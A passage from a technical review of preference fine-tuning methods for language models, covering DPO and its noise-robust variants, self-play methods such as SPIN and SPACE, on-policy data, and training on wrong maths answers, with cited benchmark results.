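$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If β is 1 and the rejected outputs come from the reference model, everything cancels except $\pi_w$, so the trained model produces outputs with the same distribution as the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that it would be unreasonable to expect DPO to produce answers much better than the chosen outputs.

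The formula allows that for smaller values of β. Suppose that 60% of chosen answers are correct, compared with 50% of rejected answers and 50% of the reference model's, and that the answers differ in no other way. With β at 1, the best model is correct 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds ratio of 1.5 is raised to the tenth power, and the best model is correct 98% of the time. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and a real model can't always distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones. But DPO can in principle go beyond its chosen outputs, for better or worse, and the 81 headings show that it sometimes does.

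The two groups' experiments disagree less than their conclusions do. In Pan and colleagues' study, even training on pairs with low-quality chosen answers doubled the starting model's score on AlpacaEval 2, so weak chosen answers helped there too. Geng and colleagues found that chosen answers far below the starting model's level limited the gains. Both groups found that widening the gap eventually stops helping. Pan and colleagues may have mostly used gaps wider than that point, but the two groups scored quality on different scales, so their gaps aren't comparable.

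The remaining disagreement is over what happens when the chosen answers are already as good as the model's own. Geng and colleagues saw little further improvement in an average over 11 benchmarks. Pan and colleagues saw large gains, but mainly on AlpacaEval 2. The same changes in the chosen answers added 1.4 to 3.0 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Better chosen answers may therefore improve a model's writing more than its knowledge.

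The rejected answers did contribute something, even though it made little difference which ones were used. Pan and colleagues also ran SFT on the best answers alone, the SFT-on-chosen baseline. On UltraFeedback it reached 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as DPO with the best and worst answers. DPO had a clearer lead on other benchmarks, with 77.4 against 74.1 on IFEval and 62.2 against 57.1 on TruthfulQA, which measures how well a model avoids common falsehoods.

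### Wrong labels

If the information in a preference pair lies in the order of its two outputs, reversed labels should be the worst flaw that preference data can have. Their effect depends on whether the errors are random. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight, and reversing a pair's label reverses its gradient. If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, the average gradient is therefore 1 − 2ε times as strong as with clean labels. It falls to half strength when a quarter of the labels are wrong and to zero when half are wrong.

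At first, random errors therefore only waste data. They do more harm later, because pairs that the model already ranks as labelled have less effect on training. Once the model gives the correct order a probability of 95%, one reversed pair cancels out 19 correctly labelled ones. With prolonged training on noisy data, the model memorises the mistakes.

Several variants of DPO try to prevent this. Write $\ell(y_w, y_l)$ for the DPO loss on one pair. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, assumes that each label has a chance ε of being wrong and mixes in the loss for the opposite order:

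$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w)$$

With ε at 0.1, training stops pushing a pair apart once the model gives the recorded order a probability of 90%. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) has a similar effect, because it replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed gap. Robust DPO instead subtracts the opposite loss:

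$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random label reversals, this loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. It works as intended only if the developer knows the reversal rate ε and the reversals are random.

In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) compared DPO, IPO and cDPO with SFT, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. When they reversed some of the labels, cDPO did no better than ordinary DPO. DPO also showed no sign of overfitting, the problem that IPO is meant to solve. However, they tested only one model and one dataset, and found no link between performance and either the amount or the quality of the preference data. Since the experiment didn't detect an effect of data quality, it may also have been unable to detect a benefit from cDPO's robust loss.

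In the same study, DPO did better with preferences from a language model than with preferences from people. One possible reason is that a single model labels more consistently than a group of annotators with different standards, which makes its labels easier to learn even if its standard is slightly off. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65% of the time, so a model's labels can often differ from human ones.

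Changing a fifth of the labels made almost no difference to DPO in Geng and colleagues' recipe, which labels the larger model's response as the better one. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models, it agreed with that rule on 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, against 63.4 for the rule. In the logistic regression example, the student can improve with even less reliable labels. When teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60% disagree, the better one is wrong nearly 40% of the time.

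Systematic labelling errors are more harmful than random ones because they don't cancel out. For example, language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the one trained on the size rule's labels, and did worse on AlpacaEval 2, which penalises length. A variant such as cDPO offers little protection against this bias because it treats every label as equally likely to be wrong.

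## Must the negative examples be the model's own errors?

Training a model to avoid an output has a direct effect on what it writes only if it might otherwise have written that output. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 20% of the time, removing that answer frees 20% of the probability for better ones. If it gives the answer once in 10,000 attempts, removing it frees only 0.01%. By this argument, the most useful rejected outputs are the model's own errors, and developers should keep collecting new ones because those errors change during training.

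Lowering the probability of an answer that a language model never writes also affects the answers it does write, because its outputs share parameters. Geng and colleagues improved a Tülu model with preference pairs written by two Qwen models, so the errors don't strictly have to be the model's own. But Xu and colleagues gained little from using translations with scrambled words as the rejected examples.

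### Fresh answers against a fixed dataset

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared on-policy and off-policy training under controlled conditions. They trained an 11-billion-parameter judge on human comparisons, treated its labels as correct, and used it to relabel four public datasets covering summaries, chat, helpfulness and harmlessness. Both methods trained a 770-million-parameter model with the IPO loss, the squared-loss variant of DPO. Off-policy training used the relabelled pairs directly. On-policy training used them to train a second judge, the same size as the model, which labelled new pairs of the model's answers throughout training.

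The on-policy version used no extra labels from the large judge, because the small judge was trained on the same pairs. It still reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and generally a higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for off-policy training and only one for on-policy training, so poor tuning of off-policy training is unlikely to explain the gap.

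They then saved every pair from an on-policy run and trained another model on them in random order. This did little better than ordinary off-policy training, except on the chat data. Light shuffling did no harm. The benefit therefore depended on the model seeing each pair at roughly the stage of training at which it had been generated.

Better answers did not close the gap either, as off-policy training improved only slightly on the SFT model when both answers in every pair came from the finished on-policy model. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the SFT model, where training starts. This fits the argument that negative examples should be the model's own errors, since the SFT model's answer would usually be the worse of the two.

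Rejected answers don't fully explain the advantage of on-policy training, though. Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with SFT on the better answer in each pair, which uses no negative examples, and on-policy training still won on most datasets. With SFT, the shuffled pairs did about as well as fresh ones. Timing may therefore matter most for rejected answers, which lose their value once the model stops making those errors.

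These were small models by current standards. The gap narrowed slowly as the trained model grew to 11 billion parameters, but did not close.

### When the model has far to go

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of fresh samples from the effect of lowering the probability of rejected answers. They designed tasks in which only answer length mattered. In one, shorter was always better, but the reference model seldom wrote very short answers. In another, the best length was the average, which the reference model already produced often. A third also rewarded short answers, but its preference data contained mostly truncated text that differed from the reference model's usual output.

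They varied freshness by sampling between 64 and 256 answers at once but updating the model on 64 at a time, so later updates in the larger batches used staler answers. They measured the effect of lowering the probability of rejected answers by comparing DPO with SFT on the chosen answers, with no new sampling in either.

| Task | Fresher samples | DPO instead of SFT on chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | better | better |
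| Average-length answers | little difference | little difference |
| Short answers, truncated data | much better | better |

DPO on fresh samples combined the two advantages and did best on both short-answer tasks. No method did much better than the others when the model already wrote good answers often. These results suggest that fresh samples and negative examples matter most when training has to make rare outputs common.

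DPO also achieved higher reward than SFT on the chosen answers in two experiments with ordinary instructions. One used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model's own answers to AlpacaFarm prompts. The other trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback answers from other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Rejected answers therefore helped in the second experiment even though they were not the model's own errors.

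The two experiments also differed in likelihood displacement, as the chosen answers became less probable for Pythia but more probable for Mistral. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's greater capacity and to the larger differences in meaning between the UltraFeedback answers. Two samples from one model tend to be similar, so on-policy pairs can be more prone to displacement, as Razin and colleagues showed in their refusal experiment.

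Later work supports on-policy data less consistently. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that off-policy data can be more effective, depending on how far alignment has progressed. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which held the source of the labels fixed and tested whether fresh samples helped. A developer choosing between real datasets may find that the off-policy one has better answers or costs less.

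Pan and colleagues describe a compromise in which the developer samples one batch of answers from the model before DPO begins and mixes the resulting pairs with existing data. This removes the need for a judge during training, but the samples gradually become less like the model's current answers as training changes it.

The difficulty of the prompts also matters. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) divided prompts into four groups by difficulty and trained a separate DPO model on each. The easier the prompts, the better the model performed. This may be because all of a model's own answers to a hard prompt can be poor, leaving no good one to choose. Difficulty made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose length-controlled win rate rose from 23.8% to 34.3% with hard prompts and to 34.8% with easier ones.

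### Pairs without human comparisons

If rejected answers constantly need replacing, people can't compare them all. Developers can label pairs automatically in several ways, but each still depends on some human work.

| What determines the chosen output | Human work that remains |
|---|---|
| A reward model's score | Prompts and comparisons to train the reward model |
| A language model's verdict | Prompts, judging instructions and the data behind the judge's own training |
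| An automatic checker | Problems, with known answers or tests |
| The size of the model that wrote it | Prompts and the data behind both models |
| Its origin as a demonstration | Prompts and demonstrations |

Language models have labelled preference data since at least 2022. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) cites early work by Bai and colleagues, who trained a reward model on preferences generated by a language model. It also cites early work by Lee and colleagues, who found that a language model's labels could match or beat human ones in reinforcement learning, and that a judge no larger than the model being trained could still improve that model.

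A judge can become less reliable as training proceeds. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the small judge became less accurate as the model's answers moved away from the judge's training data. They think this partly explains why on-policy models eventually got worse. Collecting new answers from the model may therefore also require updating the judge, which can require new human comparisons.

DPO's implicit reward can score answers without a judge, but models that used it here to rank pairs of their own answers did no better than chance throughout training. A language model given written instructions to compare two answers may do better.

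For tasks such as maths, a program can check the model's attempts by comparing each final answer with the known solution. Correct attempts become chosen outputs and wrong ones become rejected outputs. The program can label any number of attempts, but only on problems that somebody has written and solved.

### Demonstrations against the model's own answers

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the method of Chen and colleagues, needs no judge or checker. It takes an ordinary SFT dataset and has the model write its own answer $y'$ to each prompt. The demonstration $y$ becomes the chosen output and $y'$ the rejected one. If $\theta_t$ denotes the parameters at the start of a round, the loss is

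$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

This is the DPO loss with λ in place of β and the previous round's model as the reference. After each round, the new model generates the next set of rejected answers.

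Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model that had already trained on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 dialogues. They drew 50,000 prompts from the same dataset for SPIN. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

| Further training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 58.14 |
| One more pass of SFT over all 200,000 dialogues | 57.23 |
| SPIN, one round | 60.80 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 62.12 |
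| SPIN, three rounds | 62.97 |
| SPIN, four rounds | 63.16 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4 | 61.31 |

SPIN and further SFT used demonstrations from the same dataset, so this comparison is similar to one against the SFT-on-chosen baseline. Imitating the demonstrations had stopped helping, but contrasting them with the model's own answers still did. Running DPO on the GPT-4 pairs after four rounds of SPIN raised the average to 64.05, so the judge's preferences added something the demonstrations had not.

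Chen and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human data, but they also say that OpenAI's Turbo models produced the dialogues. SPIN therefore trained a model to prefer a stronger model's answers to its own, much like training on pairs of answers from a larger and a smaller model. It saved the labour of comparing answers, but the demonstrations still came from outside the model being trained.

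Two later papers from a group with rival methods found smaller gains from SPIN. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran SPIN on Zephyr, starting from a model that averaged 38.56 across ten benchmarks. SPIN peaked at 41.14 in the third round and fell to 40.62 by the fifth. SFT on the same 50,000 demonstrations reached 40.65, and SFT on all 200,000 reached 42.01.

Further SFT on UltraChat lowered the GSM8K score from 26.8 to 25.9 in Chen and colleagues' study but raised it from 25.9 to 42.3 in the later one. The training and test settings differed, and it isn't clear which difference caused the opposite results. SPIN's large lead over further SFT therefore depends on a baseline that another group did not reproduce.

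### When self-play has nothing left to learn

SPIN should stop when the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations. In any pair of answers, either one is then equally likely to be the demonstration. If training separates them by a margin $m$, the combined loss for the two cases is $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$, which is lowest when $m$ is zero, so no change to the model reduces the average loss. Chen and colleagues prove this, and also that while the distributions differ, the model can still improve for some value of λ. They acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits the performance the method can reach.

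The model may not approach that point smoothly. A round trained to its optimum multiplies the probability of each output by $(p_{\text{data}}/\pi_{\theta_t})^{1/\lambda}$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations, and rescales the results to sum to one, as in Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO. With λ at 1, one round reaches the target. Suppose the demonstrations and the model's answers differ in only one feature, such as whether an answer admits to missing information. Each round then multiplies the difference between their log-odds for that feature by $1-1/\lambda$. With λ at 0.1, the value in the first three rounds, the multiplier is −9, so a round trained to its optimum would far overshoot the target. Chen and colleagues raised λ to 5 in the last round, which gives a multiplier of 0.8, so the model would approach the target gradually. Real training stops well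 before the optimum, but the calculation shows why they needed smaller changes near the end.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, explain the instability differently. They point out that when the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the two terms in the SPIN loss cancel and every model has the same loss. But a model can match the distribution of the demonstrations without reproducing each one, and the loss then still has its minimum at the current model. There is no longer a consistent difference to learn from, however, so with a finite dataset the model may fit accidental differences between the texts.

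Their alternative, SPACE, gives each output its own term. With one generated answer per demonstration, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}\right)-\log\sigma\left(-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

The first term rewards an increase in the demonstration's probability, regardless of how the probability of the model's own answer changes. On Mistral 7B, SPACE raised the average over ten benchmarks from 48.4 to 52.4 in five rounds, whereas SPIN peaked at 49.3 and ended at 48.6. SPACE also made the demonstrations more probable, while SPIN made them less probable, a displacement also seen with DPO.

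SPIN and SPACE both benefited from fresh negative examples. In each study, the score from extra passes over the first round's answers levelled off below the score that the next round reached with new answers. The SPIN comparison is flawed because the second round trained on old and new answers together, and so had twice as many rejected answers. SPACE used only the new ones, and it gained more from newer errors than from a larger number of them. Writing three answers per demonstration instead of one raised its first-round score from 50.2 to 51.3, but by the third round both versions scored 51.8.

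### Hard and easy negatives

A rejected answer can be too easy to recognise even when the model wrote it. In SPIN, the model writes all the rejected answers and all the chosen ones come from another source, so the model can learn to tell them apart by style instead of quality, as it can with pairs from two models.

Chen and colleagues give an example of the risk. A user asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. The demonstration says that it lacks the latest data and refers the user to official statistics. After three rounds of SPIN, the model has learned to begin by saying that it lacks recent data, but not to stay cautious, and it goes on to cite a forecast of 2.3% annual growth for Horsham against 2.8% for the region. One example can't show how common this is, and in another the model stopped giving unsupported percentages.

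Sampling both answers from the same model removes most of the differences that come from using different sources, but judges still tend to favour longer answers. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Llama's answers became about 4% longer after training on hard prompts and 13% longer after training on easier ones. Some of the added length may have been useful, but training a model on its own errors doesn't guarantee that it learns only what makes an answer better.

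How accurately a model ranks the pairs in a dataset is also a poor guide to how well it writes. In the study by Tang and colleagues, off-policy models ranked 60 to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly and on-policy models did slightly worse than chance, but the on-policy models wrote better answers.

Harder negatives should make surface cues less useful. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that plausible but incorrect answers are much more effective than other negative examples, and that models trained on them become much better at telling such answers from correct ones. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) used repeated rounds of DPO to train Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter maths model, on GSM8K problems, with correct answers as the chosen outputs. The harder the rejected answers were, the better the final model performed.

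The same paper made negatives harder on general instructions by lowering the temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable tokens more strongly. This helped up to a point, but at very low temperatures the answers became too similar to one another and performance fell.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* found the opposite for plain DPO on subsets of 5,000 pairs. Easy pairs, whose two answers differ greatly in score, gave faster training and better alignment than difficult pairs, whose scores differ little.

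"Hard" means different things in the two results. A wrong answer to a maths problem is wrong however plausible it looks, so the label is reliable and the model has something definite to learn. A small difference in a judge's scores may mean that neither answer is better, or that the label is wrong, and two similar answers also increase the risk of displacement. The most promising negative examples are therefore ones that the model might write and that are clearly worse than the chosen output. When a program can verify a task's answers, it can find these examples with little effort.

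## Do language models learn more from right and wrong answers than from right answers alone?

If a maths problem has a known answer, or a coding problem comes with tests, a program can sort a model's attempts into right and wrong. Researchers can then train with or without the wrong ones. The cleanest comparison uses the same right answers in both cases, as the SFT-on-chosen baseline does.

"Learning from errors" can mean that a model becomes less likely to repeat a particular mistake on a problem it trained on, that it solves more new problems, or that it keeps using several ways of solving a problem instead of settling on one. The last of these matters when the model gets many attempts. Training can achieve one of these without the others.

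### Adding wrong answers to the same right ones

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used the same right answers for each method they compared. They had Llama 2 70B Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They compared SFT on the right solutions, DPO on the pairs, and DPO with an added SFT term, here divided by the length of the solution.

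They also ran the comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly after one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on right answers | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
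| SFT on right answers, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

With the SFT term, adding the wrong answers raised the score by 7.9 points on GSM8K and 5.0 on ARC-Challenge. SFT on twice as much data reached only 66.9 on GSM8K, so a shortage of right answers doesn't explain the baseline's lower score. On MATH the gain was 0.9 points, or 45 of the 5,000 test problems, which is small enough to be chance.

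Plain DPO did worse than SFT on both maths benchmarks. It widened the gap in probability between right and wrong solutions, so in that sense the model learned to avoid its mistakes, but it solved fewer new problems. On GSM8K, DPO also made the right solutions less probable, which fits Razin and colleagues' later argument that such displacement is likely to be harmful in maths. SFT made both right and wrong solutions more probable, presumably because they share so much text. The combined loss made the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

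Repeating the process with new solutions from the updated model raised the GSM8K score to 78.0, 81.1 and finally 81.6. Using new solutions helped more than adding pairs to a single round, which reached only 74.8 with twice as many. But as a model improves, it can run out of wrong answers to train on. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third, because the model no longer got many of the training questions wrong.

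### Finding the step that went wrong

A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a wrong solution may contain only one mistake. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) argues that training on wrong answers works best when it identifies the step that caused the failure.

They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, and used them to train DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B. After SFT on $D$ problems, the error rate fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, so doubling the data cut errors by about 10% on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

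Correct solutions that the fine-tuned model generated itself were better training data than those from the larger models. SFT on up to four of them per problem worked as well as SFT on twice as many problems with the larger models' solutions. Setlur and colleagues think this is because the model's own solutions are easier to fit, as the pretrained model already assigns them higher probability. But adding more correct solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse.

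The researchers blame steps that don't contribute to the answer. In one example, Betty has half the price of a $100 wallet and receives $45 from relatives. The model calculates that she needs $200, never uses that number, and correctly concludes that she is $5 short. A program that checks only the final answer accepts this solution, and SFT then trains the model to write the useless step. When the researchers inserted such steps into correct solutions, SFT on those solutions produced a worse model than the one that had written them.

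To find the harmful steps, they estimate the value $Q$ of a partial solution, which is the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. They do this by having the model finish the solution several times. The advantage of step $i$ is the change in value that it causes:

$$A_i = Q(x, y_{1:i}) - Q(x, y_{1:i-1})$$

If the model would succeed 80% of the time after two steps but only 10% of the time after the third, the third step has an advantage of −0.7.

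Ordinary DPO trains a model against every step of a wrong solution, including the good ones, and towards every step of a right solution, including the useless ones. Per-step DPO, a method from Hwang and colleagues, cuts off a wrong solution after its worst step. It uses the truncated text as the rejected output and a complete right solution as the chosen one. Setlur and colleagues applied this method to eight wrong solutions per problem.

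Per-step DPO performed as well as SFT trained on eight times as many problems, a gain the paper attributes to learning from incorrect answers. Ordinary DPO on whole solutions did no better than SFT. Choosing pairs that differed greatly in wording helped a little, but the results were still worse than with per-step DPO.

Adding the model's own right solutions had already had the same effect as doubling the number of problems, so the wrong ones account for roughly the remaining factor of four. According to the fitted curves, eight times as much data reduces errors by only about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, so an error rate of 30% on GSM8K would fall to 22%. The factor of eight also leaves out the extra computing. Estimating the value of every step takes many extra solutions, although a program can check them with little computation.

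Setlur and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of per-step DPO has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning, which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\; e^{A_i/\beta}\right]$$

over solutions from the SFT model. This is SFT with a separate weight for each step. With β at 0.1, a step with an advantage of 0.3 has a weight of about 20, and one with an advantage of −0.7 has a weight below 0.001. A wrong solution can therefore teach the model something through its good steps as well as its bad one. The proof applies to pairs that share the same beginning and differ in the next step, whereas most of the experiments compared a complete solution with a truncated one, so it explains the results only approximately.

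Correct solutions can also provide useful negative examples. When the researchers added correct solutions cut off at doubtful steps to the rejected outputs, errors on MATH fell further at every dataset size.

Wrong answers help only if the starting model still makes visible mistakes. In a toy task, a model had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one arm. The only hard choice was the first node, since the model could copy the others from the input. With SFT, the model tended to memorise that choice for the training graphs. Per-step DPO corrected this when it started early enough, but added nothing after long SFT. By then the model was solving the training graphs from memory, so the step it hadn't really learned appeared no more error-prone than the others.

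### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested training on wrong answers alone. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight attempts per problem. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. One model trained only on its right answers, another only on its wrong ones, and others on both, using PPO or GRPO (which scores each answer against others to the same prompt). Each model trained on its own attempts, so the set of right answers was not fixed.

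They measured Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem with $c$ right answers among $n$ samples, they estimate it as

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A model that solves a problem on 10% of its attempts has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries. More attempts help only if the answers vary.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 16 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 |
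|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

With one attempt, the model trained only on wrong answers scored within a point of the one trained with GRPO. With many attempts it scored higher than the GRPO model, while the model trained only on right answers did worse than before training. The gap on MATH is more convincing than the AIME results at 256 attempts, which are weak evidence because AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

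It is also surprising, because in theory the two kinds of training are the same. Zhu and colleagues write their losses as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[P_\theta(\text{right} \mid x)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[P_\theta(\text{wrong} \mid x)\big]$$

Every answer is either right or wrong, so the probabilities of a right answer and a wrong answer add up to one, and the two losses differ only by a constant. If training could use every possible answer, both losses would change the model in the same way. The difference must come from practical details, mainly from having only eight sampled answers to learn from.

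For example, suppose that the model with three outputs gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that A and B are right and C is wrong. If the model samples A and training raises its probability, the probabilities become 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. If it samples C and training lowers its probability, they become 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07. Rewarding A takes probability from B, although B is just as good, and the model then samples A more often in the next round. Penalising C raises the probability of both right answers.

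The same arithmetic produces the squeezing effect, which does the most harm when training reduces the probability of an output the model rarely writes. Here the model had just written the wrong answers itself, so they were less likely to be that rare.

The freed probability goes to answers that were already likely, so this kind of training depends on what the model could do beforehand. Qwen3-4B, the other model in the study, can either reason at length before it answers or reply directly. In direct mode, training on wrong answers alone raised its MATH score to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reached with long reasoning, so the model evidently had the ability already. Training on right answers alone didn't help in this mode.

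Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are strong at maths for their size. They found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps on wrong answers alone. Adding right answers at a tenth of the weight prevented the decline.

### Why right answers alone can look almost as good

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, seem to show instead that wrong answers barely matter. They tested RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which has the model write several answers to each prompt, runs SFT on the right ones and repeats this with the updated model. An improved version, RAFT++, corrects for changes in the model since it wrote the answers and limits the size of each update. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes RAFT as an alternative to traditional reinforcement learning.

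They compared these methods with GRPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that here rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones by the same amount. They trained the models on about 860,000 maths problems, with four answers to each. The scores are average accuracies over three maths benchmarks.

| Training | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
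| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models. With Llama, REINFORCE did worse than both versions of RAFT, even though it also trained on wrong answers.

The results of Xiong and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues mostly agree when compared at the same number of attempts. Xiong and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and averaged their accuracy, which measures success on a single attempt. On that measure, Zhu and colleagues also found little difference between training on right answers alone and GRPO. Training on right answers alone scored 2.2 points lower than GRPO on MATH and slightly higher on AIME 2025. It did worse only when the model had more attempts, which Xiong and colleagues didn't test.

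Both groups saw the model's answers quickly become less varied when it trained only on right ones. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed as the variety disappeared, and GRPO overtook it. There are also ways to preserve variety without using wrong answers. When Xiong and colleagues loosened the upper limit on how far a single update can raise a token's probability, Llama's answers stayed more varied and RAFT++ did better late in training.

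Studies still disagree about whether to train on problems that the model always gets wrong. Xiong and colleagues improved REINFORCE most by removing prompts for which all four answers were wrong, and argue that GRPO does well because it ignores these prompts automatically. Zhu and colleagues' wrong-only training used such prompts and still worked. One likely reason for the difference is how often these prompts came up. Before training, Zhu and colleagues' Qwen model could solve 88% of the MATH test problems at least once in eight attempts, so it would have failed every time on only about 12%. Xiong and colleagues' Llama model started at 13% accuracy. If its training problems were as hard as its tests, at least 57% of prompts would have begun with four wrong answers. Making all four answers less likely doesn't help much when the model has no good alternative.

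But that can't fully explain GRPO's success. Xiong and colleagues also tried subtracting the average reward for each prompt, which keeps the same prompts from affecting training. This version did no better than ordinary REINFORCE.

In these experiments, training on right answers alone is nearly enough for a developer who needs one good answer per question. Wrong answers are more useful for a system that generates many solutions and checks them, and they seem safest on problems that the model sometimes solves.

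Xiong and colleagues recommend choosing negative examples more carefully instead of using them all. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) proposes doing this by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

### A test on clinical tasks

Outside maths, *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Both stages used the same preferred outputs, and DPO added a rejected output to each. No task had more than 5,000 training examples.

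The models had to recognise a urinary tract infection in a short case description, answer medical exam questions, summarise hospital discharge notes, and sort patients' messages by whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply and whether the message was urgent. Each cell gives the result for Llama, then Mistral. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, where 1 is the best possible.

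| Task and measure | Before | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection or not, F1 | 0.63, 0.73 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.97 |
| Exam questions, % correct | 7, 22 | 28, 33 | 36, 40 |
| Summaries, rating out of 5 | 4.11, 3.93 | 4.21, 3.98 | 4.34, 4.08 |
| Who should reply, F1 | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.58, 0.52 | 0.74, 0.66 |
| Urgent or not, F1 | 0.81, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.85 |

SFT was enough for recognising infections, where an explicit rule required the patient to have both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. DPO improved both models on exam questions, summaries and the choice of who should reply. It improved Llama's judgement of urgency but not Mistral's. Mistral's score after SFT for choosing who should reply is 0.52 in the paper's abstract and 0.58 in its results. Its score after DPO is higher than either figure, so the discrepancy affects only the size of the gain.

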